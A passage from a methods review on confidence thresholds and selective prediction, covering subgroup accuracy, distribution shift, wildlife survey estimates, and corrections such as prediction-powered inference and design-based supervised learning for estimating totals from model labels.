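They tested five data sets in which a misleading cue usually goes with the right answer. In one set of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lung often had a chest tube, so a model could learn to look for the tube. It would fail on patients who had the fluid but no tube, who may be the ones still waiting for treatment. Average accuracy rose with the threshold on all five data sets. Accuracy in the worst group fell on a task about hair colour in celebrity photographs. On three data sets, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the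 fifth, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell to half. Accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20.

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, found the same problem in newer models that classify a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions. They used Waterbirds, a test set that pastes land birds and water birds onto land or water backgrounds. They described the classes either with the names of 200 species, whose scores they then pooled, or just with the words "waterbird" and "landbird". This table gives the error rates at target coverages of 90% and 70%:

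| Model | Descriptions | Overall error, 90% → 70% | Worst group's error, 90% → 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | Species | 12.6% → 6.9% | 30.6% → 24.0% |
| LAION CLIP | Species | 10.0% → 5.0% | 30.0% → 21.4% |
| SigLIP | Species | 2.8% → 0.7% | 6.7% → 3.5% |
| OpenAI CLIP | Two words | 27.9% → 24.6% | 57.2% → 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP | Two words | 37.2% → 34.7% | 73.0% → 78.6% |
| SigLIP | Two words | 14.6% → 10.3% | 51.2% → 52.7% |

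Overall error fell in all six rows. The worst group's error fell when it started below 50% and rose when it started above 50%, as expected from the bell-curve example. The rise for SigLIP is small enough to be chance.

The researchers also pasted the same birds onto different backgrounds. With the species descriptions, switching between land and water changed the margin 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. The confidence score therefore partly measures whether the bird matches its background.

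### Making the filter more even

One possible remedy is a confidence score that treats groups more alike. Sahoo and colleagues replaced the margin, here the gap between the top two raw scores, with the top raw score alone. On Waterbirds at 80% coverage, this cut the least-covered group's shortfall from 13–22 percentage points to 4–6, but raised overall error by about 2 points. On NICO++, which has photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, it raised error in the worst setting by 5–7 points.

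They also checked whether the new score did better than the old one with random noise added. Noise makes coverage more even by making the filter more arbitrary, so it is a useful baseline. The new score beat this baseline on Waterbirds, but not with OpenAI CLIP on NICO++.

Jones and colleagues instead trained classifiers with a method that focuses on the group with the highest error, which brought the groups to similar accuracy before any filtering. Filtering then improved accuracy in every group. The method needs a group label for each training example, so it does not help an analyst with a ready-made classifier.

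Other researchers build fairness into the rule for withholding answers. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) showed that a classifier can't always meet certain fairness criteria if it must answer every case, and Yin and colleagues (2024) balance the withheld cases across groups. The 2026 paper criticises existing methods for checking only broad groups, which can hide problems in smaller ones. It proposes deciding uncertain cases in a small subgroup with evidence from the larger groups that contain it, instead of withholding an answer.

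In a filtering test, an analyst can set each group's threshold to keep the same fraction of its predictions. The mix of groups then stays fixed, so any change in the overall result comes from within the groups. This doesn't fix a bad confidence ranking. In the dialect example, wrong labels would still be more likely than right ones to pass.

Uneven retention can also have an innocent cause. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether pupils will answer maths questions correctly. At 80% coverage, the models withheld 19% to 22% of predictions for each gender, but 15% to 18% for pupils in Years 5 to 8 and 22% to 29% for those in Years 9 to 11. The researchers think this is because older pupils get harder questions, and they don't consider the difference unfair. That is reasonable if a teacher handles the withheld cases, but an average over the remaining predictions would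 still give too much weight to younger pupils.

### Data unlike the training data

Confidence scores can also fail across a whole dataset when it differs from the training data. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs corrupted with increasing severity, and on tissue scans for cancer detection from a different hospital than the training scans. As the shift grew, accuracy at each coverage level fell further below what a perfect ranking would achieve. The models made some of the new mistakes with high confidence, so discarding uncertain cases no longer left mostly easy ones.

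Softmax helps to explain this, because it divides 100% among the model's classes using only the differences between their raw scores. Subtracting 10 from all three raw scores of the bus-shelter comment would leave every probability the same, even though such low scores might mean that the input resembles none of the classes.

Confidence can also grow as an input gets further from the training data. In a simple two-class model, the log-odds are proportional to the distance from the boundary between the classes. If a typical training example has a probability of 0.8, an input three times as far from the boundary has one of 0.985, even if the training data contained nothing like it. Text models can make a similar mistake when a familiar word appears in a new setting. A model trained on health forums might label "that gig was sick" as a complaint with high confidence, so a filter would keep the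 mistake.

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, tested fixed thresholds on new data. They trained five networks to recognise cancer in ultrasound images of thyroid nodules. When the networks agree closely, the system recommends a biopsy if the probability of cancer is high and suggests no biopsy if it is low. It sends all other images to a radiologist. They then applied the same settings to 614 images from another data set.

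| | Original data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images showing cancer | 71.5% | 38.4% |
| Average calibration error | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Biopsy recommendations that were right | 95.1% | 62.4% |

The last drop occurred partly because cancer was less common in the new data. If the system had treated cancerous and benign nodules as before, about 83% of its biopsy recommendations would have been right. The other 20 points reflect worse performance. According to the published counts, the system recommended biopsies for 10% of benign nodules in the original data and 22% in the new data.

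The system did send twice as large a share of the new images to a radiologist. A stricter setting, designed to let half the images past the agreement check, let through only 20.5% of the new ones. Such a fall in coverage at a fixed threshold is a useful warning that needs no true labels. The fall disappears if the analyst recalculates the cut-off for each new batch to reach a set coverage level, so recording the fraction that passes the old cut-off is also useful.

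Deliberate changes to the input cause similar problems. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, attacked image classifiers that had been trained to resist attacks. Models from three strong training methods still classified about half the attacked images correctly, so a perfect ranking could have accepted that half without an error. With a 5% limit on risk, the models could accept only 18% to 26% of them. Greater resistance to attacks didn't guarantee a better confidence score. Compared with standard adversarial training, one newer method raised average accuracy on clean and attacked images from 68.1% to 69.9% but slightly worsened AUGRC, from 7.85 to 8.00.

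It can help to score separately how familiar each input looks. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept a prediction only if both this score and the model's confidence pass their thresholds. This made classifiers considerably more reliable when the new inputs were very different from the training data, such as handwritten digits shown to a model trained on photographs of objects, but helped very little when they were similar. An analyst could expect this method to catch comments in the wrong language more easily than comments that use this year's slang.

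The familiarity score should not replace confidence. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) scored familiarity by how far each image was from typical training examples of its predicted class. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, this score ranked a random error as more doubtful than a random correct prediction 82% of the time, compared with 92% for confidence (the top probability). Combining the two scores also did worse than confidence alone.

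### A breakdown by class, group, source and date

An analyst can look for all these problems in one table of retention rates and error rates. Calculating the retention rates requires only the predicted labels, the confidence scores and some information about each item, such as where and when it appeared. Calculating the error rates also requires human labels for samples of kept and discarded items in each row.

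This example extends the earlier audit of 10,000 comments, in which the filter kept 80%. The figures for groups, sources and dates are invented for illustration.

| Part of the data | Comments | Kept | Error rate, kept | Error rate, discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 10,000 | 80% | 8% | 35% |
| Labelled negative | 6,000 | 83% | 10% | 19% |
| Labelled otherwise | 4,000 | 76% | 5% | 52% |
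| Standard English | 9,000 | 82% | 6% | 37% |
| Dialect | 1,000 | 60% | 27% | 27% |
| Forum A | 7,000 | 85% | 6% | 30% |
| Forum B | 3,000 | 68% | 14% | 41% |
| Last year | 6,000 | 81% | 5% | 33% |
| This year | 4,000 | 79% | 13% | 38% |

The dialect row is the most worrying. Its kept labels are wrong as often as its discarded ones, so the confidence score doesn't help identify wrong labels there. The filter also cuts the group's share of the data from 10% to 7.5%. On Forum B, confidence separates better labels from worse ones, but filtering gives the forum less weight, so any difference in opinion between the two forums will shift the filtered total.

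The two date rows have almost the same retention, but the error rate among the kept comments is more than twice as high this year. A chart of coverage over time would not show this, so the analyst needs to check a few recent labels even when coverage looks normal.

A random sample of 200 kept comments would include about 15 in the dialect, far too few to estimate the error rate reliably. The analyst should draw a separate sample for each row that matters. With 100 comments checked, an error rate of 27% has a margin of error of about 9 points.

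Combining categories is also useful, for example by listing dialect comments labelled negative separately from other dialect comments. Jones and colleagues found their worst results in such combinations. The X-ray model performed poorly on patients with fluid and no tube, which separate rows for fluid and for tubes could have hidden. Because combining categories soon leaves too few cases in each group, the analyst should choose the few combinations most likely to cause trouble before looking at the results.

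## Estimating totals without discarding uncertain cases

Filtering can remove many wrong labels and still make a total less accurate. To find out whether it usually helps, researchers need to compare filtered and unfiltered totals with the correct totals from collections that experts have labelled in full, and ecologists have several such collections.

### Tests on wildlife surveys

Whytock, Świeżewski and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data*, ran one of the most direct tests. They trained a network to recognise 26 species or groups of species in photographs from camera traps, which take a picture when an animal moves in front of them. They then applied it to 23,868 new images from 227 camera stations in Gabon, all of which an expert had also labelled. They raised the confidence threshold from 0 to 90% in steps of ten points and compared three results with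 the expert's:

- the number of species at each station
- how much of the day each of four species was active
- the occupancy of those four species, which is the probability that a species is present at a station, allowing for animals the camera missed

Filtering lowered the species counts:

| Threshold | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 70% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
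| 90% | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The slope is the number of species that the network's count gains for each extra species in the expert's count, so it should be 1. One image is enough to add a species to a station's count, so discarding the only image of a rare visitor removes that species from the count. R², which measures how closely the counts follow a straight line, rose slightly, so an analyst who only wants to compare stations might still filter, but one who wants the actual number of species should not.

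Filtering improved the activity estimates. Above a confidence threshold of 70%, the estimates for all four species were not significantly different from the expert's, but that threshold discarded about a quarter of the images. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't establish that the estimates match.

The occupancy results varied by species. This table compares the network's estimates with the expert's at a threshold of 90%:

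| Species | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Forest elephant | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Golden cat | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Chimpanzee | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The elephant estimates improved greatly as the threshold rose. The leopard and golden cat estimates were good at every threshold, while the chimpanzee estimates were consistently poor. Whytock and colleagues suspect that the network missed too many chimpanzees, but based on their figures, the problem seems more likely to be that it labelled other images as chimpanzees. At a threshold of 70%, 16.5% of the chimpanzee labels were wrong, the highest rate of the four species. The network found 88% of the remaining chimpanzee images, compared with 78% for the golden cat.

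The researchers also compared the filtered labels with the expert's labels for the same remaining images. Agreement was much better, and the differences in activity stopped being significant at a confidence threshold of 50% instead of 70%. But this comparison makes the filter look better than it is, because it removes the same images from both sets of labels and so cannot detect any harm from losing them.

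More recent studies show that a threshold can remove useful information. *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images* (Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues, 2024) applied a fixed 70% threshold to surveys in Kenya and Nepal. Species counts stayed close to the experts'. But when the researchers trained the network on data with more wrong labels, its confidence fell, the threshold removed more predictions, and some rarer species disappeared from the results. The experts' labels also showed that the nilgai, an antelope, was more common outside Nepal's Bardia National Park than inside it, but none of the networks reproduced this pattern.

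A threshold that works on one set of images may also fail on another. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of British wildlife, tuned its thresholds on 4,626 labelled images. On images from new sources, the tuned thresholds left overall accuracy almost unchanged (0.889, compared with 0.888 for the default settings), but the average share of each species' images that the system found fell from 0.866 to 0.813.

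Filtering seems most useful when false positives do the most damage, as in an occupancy model, where one wrong label can make an empty site look occupied. Filtering is most harmful when the total depends on rare cases.

### Why the best threshold depends on the answer

In the bird surveys that Navine and colleagues studied, researchers usually count every five-second clip that scores above a threshold as a call and treat every other clip as silence. If p is the true share of clips with a call, the threshold gives

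reported share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

where s is the fraction of clips with a call that score above the threshold, and f is the fraction of other clips that do. Suppose s is 80% and f is 5%:

| True share | Reported share |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.75% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% |

The missed calls and false alarms cancel only when the true share is 20%. A rarer species needs a stricter threshold, and a more common one needs a looser threshold. Choosing the right threshold therefore requires already knowing the true share.

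Navine and colleagues instead estimate the share from labelled groups of scores:

1. Sort the clips by score. Put the lowest 50% in one bin, the next 25% in another, and the next 12.5% and the top 12.5% in two more.
2. Have an expert check 50 random clips from each bin.
3. Multiply the share of calls in each bin by the bin's share of all clips, and add the results.
4. To get an interval, draw each bin's share many times from the values that fit its labels, and repeat step 3 each time.

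If the expert finds 1, 4, 15 and 40 calls in the four bins, the estimate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.25 × 8% + 0.125 × 30% + 0.125 × 80% = 16.75%. The scores don't need to be calibrated, because they only determine which bin a clip goes into. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

In recordings from Hawaii, 200 labels gave an estimate of 33.3% for the ʻamakihi, a small songbird, compared with 38.0% from full annotation. For the ʻōmaʻo, a thrush, 200 labels gave 20.0%, compared with 15.5%. The estimate for the rare ʻuaʻu, a seabird, took 800 labels and matched the full-annotation figure of 0.9%.

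Reusing these results at individual sites gave inaccurate estimates. When the researchers assumed that each bin contained the same share of calls everywhere, they estimated 12% to 26% for the ʻamakihi at three sites where it was absent. They also tried assuming that the spread of scores for calls, and the spread for clips without calls, each stayed the same across sites. This correctly gave 0% at those three sites, but 99% at a site where the true share was 75%. For the ʻuaʻu, it gave 97% at a windy mountain site where the true share was 19%, probably because the classifier had learned to associate the bird with wind. Checking clips from the site itself was much more reliable, giving 77% for the ʻamakihi where the true share was 75%.

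Newer methods use the scores directly in the ecological model. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (Haucke, Harrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACORN, which uses each score to adjust the odds that an animal was present. Suppose a species appears on 20% of days at the sites where it lives, so the odds are 1 to 4. A score four times as common on days with the animal as on days without it raises the odds to 1 to 1, or a 50% probability. ACORN then selects the items whose labels should most reduce uncertainty about occupancy, and an expert checks them. On bird recordings and camera-trap images, this method produced conclusions close to those from fully labelled data and needed substantially fewer checks than untargeted review.

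In *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data*, Cohen, Schliep and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to study the health of deer, which people score from 1 (bony) to 5 (plump). They warn that a confidence threshold could bias the results if low confidence is related to health, for example if thin deer are harder to score. Their model treats human scores and the network's confidence scores as two imperfect measurements of each deer's true condition. They had confidence scores for 104,464 images but only 92 human scores, so the results probably depend heavily on the model's assumptions about the network's errors.

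### Bounds for the discarded cases

If people have checked only the retained predictions, an analyst can still calculate the lowest and highest possible totals:

full rate = coverage × rate among kept cases + (1 − coverage) × rate among discarded cases

Suppose coverage is 0.8 and 30% of the kept comments really are complaints. If none of the discarded comments are complaints, the full rate is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If all of them are, it is 0.24 + 0.2 = 0.44, so the true rate must lie between 24% and 44%.

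The width of this range always equals the fraction discarded, so collecting more comments doesn't narrow it. When comparing two groups, if each group's rate has a range of 20 points, the difference between the rates has a range of 40.

The 30% has to be the true rate among the kept comments. If it comes from the classifier's labels, and up to 5% of those labels are wrong, the true rate could be 25–35%, and the range for the full set widens to 20–48%. Sampling error would widen it further.

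An assumption about the discarded comments can narrow the range. If between 10% and 50% of them are complaints, the complaint rate among all comments is between 26% and 34%. But labeling some of the discarded comments is usually better than arguing about the assumption. Labeling 50 of them, chosen at random, would give their complaint rate to within about 14 points, and the rate among all comments to within less than 3 points.

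### Averaging the probabilities

An analyst with well-calibrated scores can add up the probabilities instead of counting labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments with perfect calibration, the classifier labelled 200 comments neutral, but 226 really were. Adding up the probabilities gives the right answer:

| Label | Confidence | Comments | Probability of neutral | Expected neutral comments |
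|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.95 | 100 | 0.95 | 95 |
| Neutral | 0.75 | 100 | 0.75 | 75 |
| Not neutral | 0.95 | 720 | 0.05 | 36 |
| Not neutral | 0.75 | 80 | 0.25 | 20 |
| Total | | 1,000 | | 226 |

The low-confidence predictions matter here because they account for 95 of the 226 expected neutral comments, and filtering removes all of them.

Real scores usually need recalibrating first, on a random sample of labelled items from the same collection. The method assumes that the calibration holds for the whole collection and for every group the analyst compares. Suppose a classifier gives some comments a 0.3 probability of being complaints, and 40% of those comments are complaints on one forum but 20% are on another. With equal numbers from each forum, the scores are calibrated overall, but the average score is 0.3 for both forums despite their different complaint rates.

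### Correcting for known error rates

If the analyst knows how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can undo the effect on the total. Sensitivity is the fraction of real complaints that the classifier labels as complaints. Specificity is the fraction of other comments that it correctly leaves out. The corrected share is

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

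In the example with misread jokes, the classifier found all 100 complaints, so its sensitivity was 1. It also labelled 100 of the other 900 comments as complaints, so its specificity was 800/900, or 0.889. The correction turns the observed 20% into 0.089 ÷ 0.889 = 10%, the true share.

The result is very sensitive to errors in the specificity. Checking 100 comments that aren't complaints might only narrow the specificity to between about 0.83 and 0.95, and the corrected share could be anywhere from 4% to 16%. The formula can give a negative share if the observed share is lower than the assumed rate of false alarms.

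The method also assumes that the error rates from the labelled sample apply to the new data. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) include the correction as an option in Pinterest's system for estimating how often users see content that breaks the platform's rules. In practice, they prefer to monitor the error rates and keep the main figure simple.

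### Combining model labels with human labels

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) found in *Large Language Models* that regression results in finance and politics also depended on which language model and prompt were used. They argue that researchers can't assess the errors behind these differences without human labels.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), published in 2023, uses a random sample of human labels to measure the model's average error. For a class share, the estimate is

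share of model labels in the full set + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

Each label counts as 1 if it is in the class and 0 otherwise. Suppose a classifier labels 60% of 10,000 comments negative, and people check 400 of them chosen at random from all 10,000. They find 30 comments that the classifier wrongly labelled negative and 24 negative comments that it labelled something else. The human label minus the classifier's label averages (24 − 30)/400, or −1.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 58.5%.

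The 95% margin of error is about 3.6 points, compared with 4.8 points for the 400 human labels alone. Getting the same precision from human labels alone would take about 720 labels. PPI doesn't require calibrated scores or an accurate model, because the random sample measures the average error whatever causes it. But a bad model can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. Later versions prevent this by giving the model's labels less weight when they don't improve precision.

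Design-based supervised learning (DSL), also from 2023, lets people label some items more often than others, as long as every item has a known chance of selection above zero. The analyst trains a second model to predict the human label from the language model's label and other information, such as the text's source. Each item then gets a corrected label:

corrected label = g if nobody labelled the item, or g + (h − g)/π if someone did

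Here g is the second model's prediction, h is the human label and π is the item's chance of selection. Suppose a comment is negative, so h is 1, and suppose g is 0.7 and π is 0.1. The comment's corrected label is 3.7 if a person labels it and 0.7 otherwise. Over many possible samples, the average is 0.1 × 3.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1, the same as h. The analyst then uses the corrected labels in an ordinary average or regression. The analyst also divides the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so that an item's own human label doesn't influence its prediction.

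Pinterest's system also samples posts with known probabilities. A post is more likely to be sampled if many people saw it or if a safety model gave it a high risk score, and the estimate gives less weight to posts that were more likely to be sampled. If the risk scores get worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. However, a language model labels the sampled posts, so its systematic mistakes remain in the estimate.

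### Using low confidence to choose what people label

Confidence-driven inference keeps every item and uses confidence to decide where human labels are most useful. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, describe these steps:

1. Ask a language model to label every text, then ask how likely it is that each label is right.
2. Have people label a first batch, and use it to predict the model's squared error from its confidence.
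3. Set each remaining text's chance of selection in proportion to the square root of its predicted squared error.
4. Have people label the selected texts, updating the predictions from time to time.
5. Correct the model's labels with the human ones, weighting each correction by 1/π.
6. Choose the weight on the model's labels, from 0 to 1, that makes the estimate most precise.

In the earlier audit, 8% of the 8,000 high-confidence labels were wrong, compared with 35% of the 2,000 low-confidence ones. If people could label 400 comments, this rule would give each high-confidence comment a 3.3% chance of selection and each low-confidence comment a 6.9% chance. People would label about 263 high-confidence comments and 137 low-confidence ones. Most of the selected comments would still be high-confidence because there are so many of them, so the method can catch confident mistakes. Sending only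 low-confidence cases to people, as the study of education grants did, leaves those mistakes in the total.

Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on five quantities, using 500 human labels each time. The table shows the gain in effective sample size, where a gain of 100% means that 500 human labels were as useful as 1,000 without the model. The last column shows how often a 90% interval based only on the model's labels contained the value from the full human data.

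| Quantity | Confidence-driven | Equal chances | Coverage with model labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | +30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and "us" on politeness | +319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between affirming words and stance on global warming | +103% | +14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news | +30% | +21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning news | +64% | +61% | 90% |

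The model agreed with people more on the global warming task than on the others, yet its labels alone gave an association in the wrong direction.

The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing uncertain cases. The confidence-driven method also adjusted the weight on the model's labels, while the comparison method always gave them full weight. That difference alone could explain the two negative results.

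### Which method works best

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared PPI with DSL on four collections of text, using labels from four models. It measured accuracy by comparing estimated regression coefficients with those from a full set of expert labels. On average, DSL was considerably more accurate than PPI, which was more accurate than using the available expert labels alone.

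DSL was less consistent, though. On a collection of misinformation, it did worse than both PPI and expert labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers couldn't find the reason. The methods also became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested whether it helps to keep a model's full set of class probabilities instead of just its chosen label. They used three language models on tasks about opinion in news, hate speech and protests. The probabilities gave more accurate regression coefficients in only five of nine comparisons without human correction, but in all nine with correction by either a PPI-style or a DSL-style method.

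This table shows the typical error of the coefficients, in percentage points. The first number in each pair comes from probabilities and the second from labels.

| Task and model | No correction | PPI-style | DSL-style | Human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.62 / 4.86 | 5.78 / 5.99 | 4.81 / 4.86 | 5.23 |
| Hate speech, Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.16 / 5.51 | 4.84 / 5.67 | 4.66 / 4.81 | 5.23 |
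| Hate speech, Qwen3-32B | 3.84 / 3.26 | 5.62 / 6.25 | 4.78 / 4.81 | 5.23 |
| Protests, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.80 / 3.98 | 4.40 / 5.21 | 4.12 / 4.26 | 5.19 |
| Protests, Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.46 / 3.47 | 4.38 / 5.34 | 4.09 / 4.26 | 5.19 |
| Protests, Qwen3-32B | 4.06 / 3.41 | 4.53 / 5.40 | 4.30 / 4.40 | 5.19 |

With ordinary labels, the PPI-style correction did worse than human labels alone in all six rows, because it gave the model's output full weight. When it used probabilities instead, it did better than human labels alone in four of the six.

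The uncorrected protest estimates were the most accurate. With 450 human labels, the correction added more random error than the bias it removed. This doesn't justify skipping the correction, because an analyst can't know in advance how large the bias is. On the news task, Qwen's uncorrected probabilities gave an error of 16.80, and DSL-style correction reduced it to 11.30.

With DSL-style correction, keeping probabilities modestly reduced the number of human labels needed for the same accuracy, by about 6% to 12% for news and 7% to 11% for protests. For hate speech, the reduction at 150 labelled comments ranged from roughly zero to 6%.

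### Human values in news and manifestos

An estimate can get the overall total right and still distort the differences between groups. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, tested both totals and group differences on sentences from news articles and party manifestos in nine languages, all translated into English. Their classifier identifies which of 19 values, such as security or achievement, a sentence appeals to. They compared its results with experts' labels for 14,569 sentences.

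The total depended heavily on the decision rule, the cut-off that turns a probability into a label. Like the bird-call threshold, this cut-off counts low-scoring cases as negative instead of discarding them. The usual cut-off of 0.5 undercounted mentions of values by 39%. Researchers often tune the cut-off to maximise macro-F1, which balances missed and false labels for each value and averages the results. This overcounted mentions by 28%, because macro-F1 ignores sentences correctly left unlabelled and so favours generous labelling of rare values.

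Yeste and Rosso then set a cut-off for each value so that the classifier assigned that value as often as the experts had in a separate labelled sample. This brought the total to within 1%. Macro-F1 barely changed (0.336 instead of 0.335), so comparing the two rules on that score alone would not have shown the improvement in the total.

Differences between groups were harder to estimate accurately. Suppose a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences, and the classifier finds half of the real cases and wrongly detects the value in 5% of the other sentences. The estimated rates will be 11.3% for manifestos and 7.7% for news, which shrinks the difference from 8 points to 3.6.

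This table shows the size of the differences as a ratio to the experts' results, so 1 is ideal. The last column covers the 126 differences between languages that were significant in the experts' labels.

| Method | Error in the total | Size of manifesto–news differences | Size of language differences | Language differences detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 0.5 | −39% | 0.72 | 0.38 | 42% |
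| Cut-off tuned for macro-F1 | +28% | 1.17 | 0.69 | 52% |
| Cut-offs matched to experts' rates | +1% | 0.96 | 0.58 | 49% |
| Averaged calibrated probabilities | 0% | 0.66 | 0.37 | 58% |
| Counts corrected for error rates | +4% | 2.56 | 1.60 | 37% |
| PPI within each group | 0% | not reported | not reported | 86% |

Averaging the calibrated probabilities gave the right total but made the differences between manifestos and news too small, while correcting for error rates made them far too large. The correction applied the same error rates to both kinds of text, but for one value, concern for others' welfare, the classifier wrongly labelled 8.1% of manifesto sentences and only 2.8% of news sentences. The extra false labels in manifestos had already widened the difference, and the correction then multiplied it. Manifestos led on this value by 10.2 points in the experts' labels and by 30.4 points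 in the corrected counts.

Using PPI separately in each group worked best for languages because it measured each group's errors directly. It needed about 20 labelled documents per language to do better than simple counts on the clearest differences, and it did worse with about six. The gain may be partly artificial because a different team labelled each language, and the correction also reproduces each team's labelling habits. The teams marked a value in 30% to 86% of sentences.

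### When filtering is still a useful check

Filtering is still useful when an analyst has no human labels yet and needs to decide which class or topic to check first. It can also improve an estimate when false alarms are the main problem, as with the elephants in Gabon, but the analyst should confirm this on labelled data from the same setting. A strict threshold also makes sense for collecting clear examples, even though it would distort a total.

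An analyst with human labels for a random sample of cases can apply the filter to the model's errors instead of its labels. This means calculating the average difference between the human and model labels at each threshold, separately for the kept and discarded cases. In the audit of 10,000 comments, the model overstated the negative share by 4 points among the kept comments and understated it by 15 points among the discarded ones. These errors happened to offset each other, but the total would be less accurate for a similar collection with fewer uncertain comments.
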